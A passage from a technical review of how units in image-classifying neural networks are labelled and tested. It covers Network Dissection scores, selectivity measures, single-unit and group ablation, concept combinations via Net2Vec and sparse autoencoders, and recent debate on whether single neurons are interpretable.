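| Without dropout | 49.2% | More for textures, fewer for objects |
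| With batch normalisation | 50.5% | Markedly fewer |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, here in the fully connected layers. Batch normalisation rescales each channel's values to a common average and spread, which speeds up training. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets a network rotate its axes more easily during training, with an effect like that of the random rotations. They did not test this explanation, and it is incomplete because rescaling channels one at a time doesn't mix them. ResNet uses batch normalisation throughout yet has the most unique detectors, so the effect of batch normalisation may depend on the rest of the design.

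The version with batch normalisation was the most accurate of these AlexNets but had the fewest detectors. Across different networks, however, Zhou and colleagues found that those with more unique object detectors tended to provide better features for classifying other image collections. There were exceptions. On some collections of objects, a ResNet trained on ImageNet provided the best features even though the scene-trained ResNet had more object detectors, so apparently it also matters whether the detectors suit the task.

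Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, slightly more than one pass through the 2.4 million images of Places205. The researchers found no sign that conv5 as a whole went through a texture stage before an object stage. Single units did change, however, and two of them detected roads before they became detectors for cars and aeroplanes.

*Fine-tuning* a network, which means continuing its training on a new task, also changes what some units detect. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on Places365, 139 of its 256 conv5 units kept their concepts, and 135 did when a Places365 network was fine-tuned on ImageNet. In the ImageNet network, one unit switched from white dogs to waterfalls, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. Of the 117 units that changed in that network,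 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with similar colours and 13 to a similar type of object. The other eight had no clear connection between their old and new concepts. A unit's label therefore describes its current use, and the visual pattern it responds to may persist when the label changes.

### What the score leaves out

The most obvious limit is Broden's vocabulary, which has no label for the corner of a room, so a unit that responds to corners cannot count as a detector. A unit can also be too specific. One that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would overlap with a small part of the regions labelled "chair", and its score might fall below 0.04.

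The vocabulary could also distort comparisons between networks. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out that Broden lacks the animal species needed to describe late units in ImageNet models, and that its labels better suit networks trained on Places. Some of the advantage of scene training may therefore come from the choice of labels. The rotation test avoids this problem because it compares two versions of the same layer.

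Network Dissection gives each unit only one label. A unit that responds equally to cats and cars counts as one detector at most, just like a unit that responds only to cats, so the number of detectors is a poor guide to how many units respond to more than one concept. The method also misses any concept that several units represent jointly.

Finally, a unit's mask depends only on its highest 0.5% of values. Zhou and colleagues tried cutoffs that kept between 0.25% and 4% of the values. They found fewer objects with the strictest cutoff, while more units matched general concepts such as colours with looser ones. At the usual cutoff, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at a loose cutoff the best label for both was "brown". The word "horse" describes that unit's strongest responses, but its weaker ones follow a different pattern.

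### Later ways of labelling units

In 2020, Mu and Andreas allowed a unit's label to combine concepts instead of naming only one, as in "(cat OR car) AND white", usually with no more than three concepts. Suppose a unit's mask has 100 pixels, 40 of them on cats and 40 on cars, and the images contain 80 cat pixels and 80 car pixels. The label "cat" scores 40/140 = 0.29, while "cat OR car" scores 80/180 = 0.44.

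Longer labels nearly always fit better. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, note that with no limit on length the best possible IoU would approach 1, so a compositional label that passes 0.04 is weaker evidence than a single word that does. There are too many combinations of concepts to try them all, so earlier researchers extended only the few most promising ones at each step. La Rosa and Gilpin developed an algorithm that always finds the best label of a given length. The usual search had missed it for 9% of units in ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. Among the AlexNet units with a different label, however, the average IoU rose only from 0.046 to 0.049, so the wording of a compositional label is less reliable than its score.

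Other methods let users choose their own concepts instead of relying on Broden's fixed vocabulary. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), La Rosa and Gilpin replaced Broden's hand-drawn regions with masks from segmentation models, which can outline whatever a user names. CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2023, needs no outlines and instead uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025), which adapts the method to breast X-rays, describes the steps. A user chooses a set of images and a list of words, and CLIP scores how well each word fits each image. The program then records a unit's activation on the same images and picks the word whose scores best match the activations. The list can contain any word, but the program doesn't check whether the unit is active in the part of the image that shows the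 concept.

With so many methods, researchers also need to know which measures of label quality they can trust. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures in two ways. They started from the correct concept for a unit and either removed half of its labels at random or added as many false ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. IoU and four other measures, including correlation, passed.

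One way to score a label is by the share of a unit's top images that fit it, but this measure failed completely in a test with added false labels. In the paper's example, a unit that responds to pets is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Only the dogs and the cat activate it, and all three are animals, so "animal" scores 100%, the same as "pet". IoU gives "pet" a score of 1 but "animal" only 0.5, because it also counts the three animals that didn't activate the unit. The same criticism applies to the human check of Network Dissection, in which raters saw only the most active regions. The 71% acceptance rate could therefore include labels that are too general, while the IoU scores behind the rotation test are more reliable.

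A unit's label can also depend on which images are in the test set. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) drew 100 random resamples of the test images and labelled units of ResNet-50 on each. Network Dissection gave more stable and more concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, which produced words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". However, CLIP-Dissect sometimes found a concept that Network Dissection missed. Yan and colleagues suggest that location information makes Network Dissection more stable. They also show that an IoU estimate is less certain when few images contain the concept or activate the unit. This is a concern for Broden's scenes, which have an average of 38 images each.

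A stable label may still describe only part of what a unit does. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation*, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how well labels predict a unit's activation across all of ImageNet's validation images, using another image-and-text model to identify which images contain each concept. For the last block of ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.12 for Network Dissection, 0.14 for compositional labels and 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect. The best method with one concept per unit reached 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation in a unit's activation. Weighted sums of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", raised the correlation to 0.29 with four or five concepts per unit. Errors by the image-and-text model may lower all these figures, but when people judged the images for 100 of the units, the best one-concept labels still averaged only about 0.2.

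## How selective the detectors are, and what happens when they are removed

Calling a unit a lamp detector suggests that it responds to most lamps and little else, and that the network relies on it to recognise rooms with lamps. Researchers have tested the first claim by counting a unit's correct and mistaken responses over a whole dataset, and the second by switching the unit off.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

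A unit's top images can all show lamps even if the unit misses most lamps. Suppose a collection of 100,000 photographs includes 1,000 of lamps, and the 100 photographs that activate one unit most strongly all show lamps. The table shows how many photographs activate the unit above each of three possible cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Lamps above it | Other pictures above it | Share of lamps found | Share of pictures above it that show lamps |
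|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 0 | 10% | 100% |
| Medium | 400 | 3,600 | 40% | 10% |
| Low | 900 | 29,700 | 90% | 3% |

At the high cutoff, the unit makes no false alarms but finds only one lamp in ten. At the low cutoff, it finds nine in ten, but nearly all the pictures above the cutoff show something else. The top 100 images reflect only the high-cutoff result. They overstate the unit's selectivity because a small minority of lamps, perhaps the lit ones, can fill all 100 places.

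Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found this pattern in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They recorded activations for the 721,536 photographs the network classified correctly. They then compared several measures of selectivity for 233 channels of conv5 and about 5,000 units in fc6 and fc7, the two fully connected layers that follow it.

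| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the unit's top 60 images that belong to one class |
| Class selectivity | Average activation for one class minus the average for all others, divided by the sum of the two |
| Recall at perfect precision | Share of a class that activates the unit more than any image from another class does |
| Informedness | Share of a class above the cutoff minus the share of other images above it, at the best cutoff |

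Many units looked highly selective when measured by precision or class selectivity. In fc7, 14 units had a precision above 0.9, and 1,487 had a class selectivity above 0.9. But the highest recall at perfect precision for any hidden unit was 0.08. That unit had a precision of 0.97 for Monarch butterflies, yet at least one picture of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarchs did.

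Another Monarch unit, in fc6, had 59 Monarchs among its top 60 images. These were less than 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the dataset, and 72 others did not activate the unit at all. Although the unit's informedness was 0.82, Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above the best cutoff were not Monarchs. This is possible because Monarchs are so rare. For example, informedness is 0.82 if 94% of Monarchs and 12% of other images exceed the cutoff, but that 12% is about 86,000 images, compared with fewer than 1,200 Monarchs.

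Gale and colleagues concluded that none of these units should be called an object detector, though they accept that the choice of standard is a matter of terminology. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, by Bau and colleagues, applies the term more freely. One channel in their scene-trained VGG-16 separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from everything else with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on aeroplanes and on other pictures) of 85.6%. That corresponds to an informedness of 0.71, lower than the Monarch unit's. The two teams therefore disagree more about the word "detector" than about how units behave. Either unit's activation would be good evidence of its object in a collection where half the pictures show it, but weak evidence where only one in 500 does.

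The Monarch units are in fully connected layers. The highest precision among the conv5 channels was 0.77, measured over the top 100 images. But this test covers only ImageNet's own classes, so a channel that responded perfectly to wheels would fail it, because wheels appear in many classes.

Gale and colleagues also tested channels that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. They used 100 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Three of the classes are kinds of bus, so 300 of the 100,000 images were bus pictures.

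| Network | Bus channels tested | Bus pictures in the top 100, best channel |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, trained on Places365 | 7 | 53 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on Places365 | 17 | 41 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet | 25 | 58 |

A random set of 100 images would include a bus picture only about a quarter of the time, and all 49 channels responded more strongly on average to buses than to other things. Still, in the ImageNet GoogLeNet, the channel with the highest IoU for buses had no bus pictures among its top 100 images. The labels may explain some of this, because each ImageNet photograph has only one class. A bus in the background of a picture labelled as something else therefore counts as a false alarm, but it would count as a match under Network Dissection.

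Feature visualisations gave little evidence of object detectors either. The researchers showed people 100 optimised images for each unit and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of viewers said yes for only 4.3% of conv5 channels, compared with 59.3% of the output units, which are trained to represent classes. The instructions ruled out colours, shapes and textures, so channels that respond to those could not count.

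No hidden unit in AlexNet met the strictest standard, under which every image of a class activates the unit more than any other image does. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, found units that separated a class perfectly in small networks with a single hidden layer, trained on 500 artificial patterns in ten classes. Usually up to 10% of the hidden units were perfectly selective. The number of such units peaked at a layer width of about 1,000 and their share at about 500, and each declined beyond its peak, possibly because such codes are less useful when a network has spare capacity. These results may not carry over to image classifiers, because the researchers had built a shared block of ones into each class, and far fewer selective units appeared when the network had one output per class, as image classifiers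 do.

### Removing one unit at a time

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, report that a neuron's highest activations account for a very small percentage of its causal effect. Weaker activations often come from very different inputs. Ablation tests a unit's role more directly.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether class-selective units matter more than others. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They then ablated, or removed, one unit at a time and measured how much the network's test performance fell.

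They used the class selectivity measure from the table above. If a unit's average activation is 3 for the class that activates it most and 1 for the rest, its selectivity is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. In the MNIST network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ResNet, removing highly selective channels did no more damage than removing others.

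Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods that focus on highly selective units may be misleading. They also found that batch normalisation made channels less selective and the network more robust to the removal of many channels. This fits the earlier finding that an AlexNet with batch normalisation had fewer detectors but slightly higher accuracy.

They also questioned the link Bau and colleagues had found between more detectors and better performance, since larger networks may have more detectors simply because they have more units.

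There are two reasons not to apply the main result of Morcos and colleagues directly to lamp detectors. First, they measured selectivity for output classes and note that they did not test it for other features. A lamp unit in a scene network may respond in bedrooms, hotel rooms and living rooms without favouring any one of them. Second, their selectivity measure has flaws. Gale and colleagues describe an fc7 unit that scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, although the most common class among its top images was orangutans, at 14%.

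### Losses class by class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that most of what a unit does doesn't show up in overall accuracy. They removed single channels from AlexNet and ResNet18 models trained on ImageNet and Places365, and measured how accuracy changed for each class.

One conv5 channel in the Places365 AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the conv5 channels, removal lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class.

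Removing the bed channel lowers overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, despite much larger losses on youth hostels and bedrooms, because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes. A 23-point loss in one class lowers that average by 0.06 points (23/365). The 0.2-point drop corresponds to about 73 points summed over all classes, and youth hostels and bedrooms together account for 38 of them. Some classes gained slightly when a channel was removed, which offset part of the loss elsewhere.

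Zhou and colleagues confirmed that the more class-selective a channel was, the less its removal reduced overall accuracy. They also found that removing more selective channels did more damage to the worst-affected class. Removing a channel that responds to a general texture may cause small losses in hundreds of classes, whereas removing one that responds to waterfalls can greatly reduce accuracy on a single class and hardly affect the average. Morcos and colleagues were right that selectivity does not predict overall importance, but that does not mean selective units are useless.

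The worst loss among 365 classes is likely to be fairly large just by chance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random, set one of the new directions to zero, and rotated the result back. Removing random directions hurt the worst-affected class less than removing real channels did. Removing channels also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was tiny. The rotation test in Network Dissection showed that the unit axes are special in what activates them, and this control shows that they are also special in how the network uses them.

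The researchers also tested whether a channel's concept labels could predict which class depended on it most. They trained a simple classifier on the concept scores of conv5 channels from three AlexNets and applied it to two others. It picked the right class out of 365 for 38.67% of the channels. A channel's labels therefore give some information about its role, but they usually do not identify the class that depends on it most.

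Most classes depended on more than one channel. Zhou and colleagues removed channels one by one, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five channels were removed and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number at random made almost no difference.

How widely a layer spreads this information also depends on training. Applying dropout to half of the conv5 channels greatly reduced the damage from removing any one of them, but left far fewer interpretable channels and lowered the network's accuracy by 2%. Single channels in conv4 became more important, as if that layer had taken on some of the specialised processing. Dropout does not always push a network towards distributed codes, however. In the small networks that Gale, Martin and Bowers studied, high rates of dropout produced more units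 that were perfectly selective.

### The channels behind a ski resort

Bau and colleagues measured how much a network's accuracy on a class depends on a small group of channels. They studied the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. For each class, they ranked the channels by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on that class in the training images. They then removed groups of channels and tested the network on new images.

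The four channels most important for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The single-class test measured how well the network distinguished images of one class from all others, with the two groups balanced so that guessing would score 50%.

| Channels removed | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
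| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important channels for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%. About 4% of the layer's channels therefore carry most of the information that the layer contributes to a given class.

The groups for different classes must overlap, however, because there are 365 groups of 20 but only 512 channels. The average channel belongs to about 14 groups. Bau and colleagues found that channels among the four most important for more classes also matched concepts more closely. We would expect this if concepts such as snow and trees are parts that the network reuses for many scenes. It may also help explain why selectivity for a single class is a poor guide to importance.

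Bau and colleagues chose these channels by how much removing them hurt classification, and looked at the labels afterwards. The experiment shows that a few channels matter to each class, but it is weaker evidence that they matter because they detect the labelled concept. For example, a channel labelled "snow" could help to identify ski resorts because it responds to bright, smooth slopes.

### Switching units on and off in an image generator

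A better test is to choose units by their labels and predict what changing them will do. Bau and colleagues did this with a generative adversarial network, whose generator turns random numbers into realistic pictures. The generator computes the image from its units' activations, so a unit that matches trees is part of the process that draws them.

In a generator of outdoor church scenes, the researchers found the 20 units in one layer whose activity best matched the trees in the generated images. Setting these units to zero reduced the tree area by 53.3% over 10,000 images. The buildings stayed the same, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had blocked them. Since nearly half of the tree area remained, other units must also contribute to drawing trees.

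They then forced 20 door units to high values at chosen places. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there had been a window, in a size and style that suited the surroundings. Adding one in the sky or on a tree was almost impossible. The door units therefore have the effect their label predicts, but later layers determine whether a door fits. In the earlier *GAN Dissection* (2018), removing 20 of 512 units erased several kinds of object, but tables and chairs in conference rooms usually only became smaller and sparser.

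However, a unit that responds selectively to a concept may not play a causal role. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) describes 36 neurons in an image-reconstruction model that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy kind of noise. Restoring only these neurons to their noise-free state did not improve the reconstruction.

### When other units compensate

If removing a unit does damage, the network was using it in some way, but a unit may still matter even if removing it does none. Suppose two units respond to lamps, and a later unit takes the larger of their two values. Removing either one changes nothing as long as the other responds equally strongly, so testing them one at a time would put the importance of each at zero. Removing both would stop the later unit from responding to lamps.

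Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, make this objection to single-unit ablation in general, including Morcos's own earlier experiments. They cite a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues in which removing units one at a time reproduced Morcos and colleagues' result, but removing many together suggested that selectivity is beneficial.

Removing larger components together can do far more damage than removing them one at a time would suggest. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) found that removing all processing blocks of one type from an image classifier did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the losses from removing them singly. The amount of compensation also varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies attention heads, which are components of transformer models, in systems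 that answer questions about images. Removing a group of heads changed some answers, and for 85.5% of those answers in one model and 35.3% in another, no single head was enough to cause the change.

A backup can be hard to find before the main component is removed, because it may do little until then. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of language models, shows that measurements on an intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The paper proposes removing the main components first, then looking for others whose removal has become more damaging.

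Compensation makes it especially hard to compare narrow and wide layers. A wide layer has room for more units that detect the same thing, so removing one lamp unit may do less damage even if the network relies on lamps as much as a narrower one does. The same caution applies when researchers remove random units to count how many a wide network can do without.

Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance, because any unusual input may disrupt later layers. Kousar and Zia compared each removal with a disturbance of the same size, made by shuffling the values among the channels. In MambaVision, the shuffled version did almost as much damage as removing a single block, so most of that damage did not depend on what the block had computed. In DeiT-Small, another image classifier, removal did more damage than the shuffled version, by up to 4.2 percentage points. The replacement value also matters.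 Morcos and colleagues found that fixing channels at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero.

Finally, removing a unit from a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn such a unit. The other layers developed with the unit in place, and the network might have learned a different solution without it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised class selectivity in all channels. Reducing selectivity raised the test accuracy of a ResNet18 by over 2% on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

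With the penalty, even the most selective combinations of channels that Leavitt and Morcos could find were less selective than before, so selectivity had not simply moved from single channels to combinations. A network can therefore classify images well with few class-selective units, even though ordinary training produces many. But such units may have a temporary role, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important for learning in the first few passes through the training data.

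## Concepts spread over several channels

Even the best detectors miss much of the concept they are named after. One explanation is that a network often uses several channels to represent a concept, so each channel carries only part of it. Network Dissection cannot test this because it scores channels one at a time.

### Learning a combination for each concept

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, looked for the weighted combination of channels that best matches each concept. They used the Broden images, mostly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and set two tasks. The first was segmentation, or outlining the concept in an image, for the 682 concepts with outlines. The second was classification, or deciding whether an image contains the concept, for 1,189 concepts.

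For segmentation, they first reduced each channel to a yes or no at every position, using the same cutoff as Network Dissection. They then learned a weight for each channel and calculated

M(x; w) = σ(Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ])

Here Aₖ(x) is the activation of channel k, Tₖ is its cutoff, and 1[...] is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A position counts as part of the concept if this value is above 0.5, which happens when the weights of the active channels add up to more than zero.

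Suppose the combination for dogs weights a muzzle channel at 1.2, a fur channel at 0.6 and a sheep channel at −1.5. A position that activates the muzzle and fur channels scores 1.8 and counts as dog, while one that activates the fur and sheep channels scores −0.9 and does not. A negative weight on one channel can therefore cancel false positives from another.

For classification, Fong and Vedaldi averaged each channel's activation over the whole image before weighting it, and balanced the test images so that guessing would score 50%. In both tasks, they learned the weights on one set of images and tested them on another.

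Combinations did better on average than the best single channel in all five layers and on both tasks. They typically improved segmentation scores two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels. Some scores rose fourfold even for colours, which are simple enough for the first layer to detect.

In conv5, combinations of channels did at least as well as the best single channel for 88% of concepts in classification but only 76% in segmentation. Most of the exceptions seem to reflect a shortage of data. Of the 133 exceptions in conv5 classification, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples. In segmentation, many of the exceptions were objects that covered less than 1% of the image.

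To find out how many channels a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the channels with the largest weights and learned new weights for those. The table shows roughly where adding more of conv5's 256 channels stopped helping.

| Task | Type of concept | Channels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Materials and parts | 8 |
| Segmentation | Objects | 16 |
| Segmentation | Colours | 128 |
| Classification | Scenes | 15 |
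| Classification | Most other types | 50 |

These are averages for each type, and the figure for materials and parts may be too low, because learning became less stable as the number of channels grew. Still, 16 of 256 channels is a small group. Similarly, in Bau and colleagues' experiment with ski resorts, 20 of 512 channels carried most of the information about a class.

Self-supervised networks gained more from combining channels, with scores five to six times as high as for single channels. Zhou and colleagues had found few object detectors in such networks. The larger gain suggests that some of the missing concepts were present but spread over several channels, so a low count of detectors does not mean that a network has failed to learn the concepts.

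If a weighted combination of channels detects a concept well, the layer contains the information needed to find that concept. Fong and Vedaldi used labels to learn the weights and did not test whether later layers depend on the combination, so the network itself may not combine the channels in this way.

### Channels that serve many concepts

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts each channel was the best match for. In segmentation, about 15% of the first layer's channels were the best match for at least 20 concepts. Some sharing is unavoidable because the layer has far fewer channels than there are concepts, and every concept has a best-matching channel even if none matches it well.

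Concepts that share a channel in later layers are often similar. One conv5 channel responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it helps to identify all three. The learned weight vectors for dogs and cats also have a cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The two concepts therefore rely on many of the same channels, probably because dogs and cats look alike.

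### Why rotation still destroys detectors

Randomly rotating a layer removed 80% of its unique detectors, which is consistent with most concepts needing several channels. Single channels can match concepts much better than random directions do and still match them less well than directions chosen to fit a concept.

Suppose a concept's direction gives equal weight to eight of 256 channels. Its cosine similarity to each of the eight is 1/√8, or about 0.35. After a random rotation, its similarity is about 0.06 to a typical channel and probably about 0.18 to the closest one. The best single channel is therefore about twice as well aligned before the rotation as after. If the concept were spread equally over 64 channels, its similarity to each would be 0.125, and rotation would not worsen the best match. The loss of detectors after rotation thus suggests that many concepts are concentrated in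 a few channels.

Fong and Vedaldi's weights support this. For 82% of the concepts in conv5 segmentation, channels that matched the concept better on their own tended to receive larger positive weights.

### Finding directions without labels

Net2Vec can find only concepts that people have already labelled. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns directions from the activations alone. It is a second network, with an encoder that turns a layer's activations a into a longer list of values z, and a decoder that tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

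z = f(W₁(a − b) + c)

â = W₂z + b

Here f is a function such as the ReLU. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b and c to reduce the difference between a and its reconstruction â while keeping most values in z at zero. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the layer's activation space, and the matching value in z gives its strength.

Suppose a layer with two units represents a dog as (1, 0), a lamp as (0, 1) and a wheel as (0.7, 0.7). The activations (0.7, 0.7) could mean a wheel at full strength or a faint dog and a faint lamp. A sparse autoencoder tends to decode them as a wheel, because that uses one direction instead of two. This is usually right if few concepts appear at once, but it would be wrong for a picture that contains a faint dog and a faint lamp.

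In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue that such methods should recover meaningful concepts if few are present at a time and their activations add together. They tested the second condition on a vision transformer, an image model that is not convolutional. Adding its activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball gave a result close to its activations for a picture of both. Ten further examples, a small sample, gave similar results.

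The first results for InceptionV1 concerned curve detectors, which respond to curved lines at particular angles. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known family of units. Anyone who examined only single units would have concluded that the network lacked these detectors. According to *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), Gorton also found interpretable features in mixed5b, a layer near the end of the network.

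*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* used a simpler method than a sparse autoencoder to find directions in an early, 256-channel layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. It sorted images into groups with similar activations and used the centre of each group as a direction. To score a direction, it took the five images that activated it most and used another image network to measure how similar they were. The group centres scored higher on average than either single channels or the directions from a sparse autoencoder. They also scored higher than single channels in tests with less extreme images, though the advantage was largest for similarity in colour and smaller for similarity in category.

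This score is only a rough substitute for human judgement. The researchers used the same similarity measure to predict people's choices about units in an ImageNet version of the network. It did moderately well for early layers, reaching up to 0.71, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The method also has a built-in advantage, because it groups images by similar activations and the score is higher when images are similar.

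In *Local vs distributed representations* (Colin and colleagues, 2024), human participants found features made from sparse combinations of units easier to interpret than single neurons, and the difference was greater in deeper layers.

### Measuring mixed units in two layers of ResNet-50

If single units are harder to interpret in deeper layers, one reason could be that more of them are mixed. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, scored how mixed the channels are in the last two stages of ResNet-50 (layer3 and layer4). For each channel, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most and used CLIP to sort them into two to five groups. They measured how well separated the groups were, how closely they matched the images' class labels, and how clearly CLIP could name each one. They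 then compared each measurement with a chance level and multiplied the three results.

Layer4 scored much higher, with its median channel above three quarters of the channels in layer3. The top patches of one layer4 channel split almost evenly between column-like structures and foliage, while a lower-scoring channel responded consistently to dog faces.

There are reasons to doubt that this shows more mixing in layer4. The index is higher when groups match class labels, so a channel for dogs could score highly if its patches split neatly by breed. Deeper channels respond to more class-like things, so their groups may match the labels better even if each channel has a single general subject. Gupta and Kumar's examples of what high-scoring layer4 channels respond to include dog faces, car wheels and bird wings, which sound like single concepts.

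The calibration is also questionable. Gupta and Kumar estimated the chance level for the separation of the groups by randomly rotating CLIP's descriptions of the patches, but rotation preserves every distance between patches, so the groups should be just as well separated afterwards. Channel rankings based on 40 patches correlated at only about 0.42 with those based on 50, and the naming part of the score correlated at about 0.21 between two text encoders. The paper also gives two very different figures, 0.599 and 0.987, for how well the index distinguishes layer4 channels from chance. The index is better suited to picking out channels for closer inspection than to comparing layers.

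### Checking and improving the decompositions

The measures used to judge sparse autoencoders have similar problems. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained three types of sparse autoencoder on three vision transformers and three image collections. In all 27 combinations, the autoencoder reconstructed the activations well, accounting for at least 89% of their variation. But two measures of interpretability, both meant to reflect how clear a feature's meaning is, gave low scores and did not correlate with each other.

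For one of these measures, a language model describes a feature from captions of image patches that activate it, then uses the description to predict how strongly other patches will activate it. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Chiaburu and colleagues compared this measure with the performance of 16 people and found a correlation of 0.62, but they tested only two features and the 95% confidence interval was wide (0.13 to 0.87). A claim that sparse autoencoders give cleaner features than single units may therefore depend on the measure.

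Sparse autoencoders also lose some of the information in a layer. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting each mixed unit into subunits that add up exactly to the original. The method takes the inputs that activate a unit most and calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to its activation. If different groups of earlier units activate it on different inputs, each group gets its own subunit.

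Suppose a unit has a weight of 2 for an earlier cat unit, 3 for a car unit and 1 for an edge unit that contributes to both responses. DUNE can replace it with a cat subunit whose weights are 2, 0 and 0.5, and a car subunit whose weights are 0, 3 and 0.5. The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so the network's output does not change.

The main test used DINOv2, a vision transformer. DUNE preserved the original network's accuracy of 84.3%, while some other methods lost almost 7 percentage points. On a test of how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation over the whole dataset, the original units scored 10.5, the best sparse autoencoder 33.0 and DUNE 34.1. DUNE also works on some convolutional layers, but it treats each unit separately, so subunits from different units may represent the same concept. It can therefore separate a unit's meanings without bringing together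 the parts of a concept spread over several units.

### The return to single neurons in 2026

Some researchers now argue that decomposition is often unnecessary. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* by Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for mixed units in InceptionV1. The paper blames design problems that affected the later layers, and weak tools for studying them. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original network. Cammarata found that 99–100% were after standard improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

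The essay also revisits a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata once thought that later neurons recovered the car feature from that combination of neurons, but now reports that none do. Finding a concept in a combination of channels therefore doesn't show that the network uses it.

Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and some of the new interpretations are debatable. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the unit known for responding to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, although the optimised images in *Zoom In* suggested otherwise. The report also quotes critics, including Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch.

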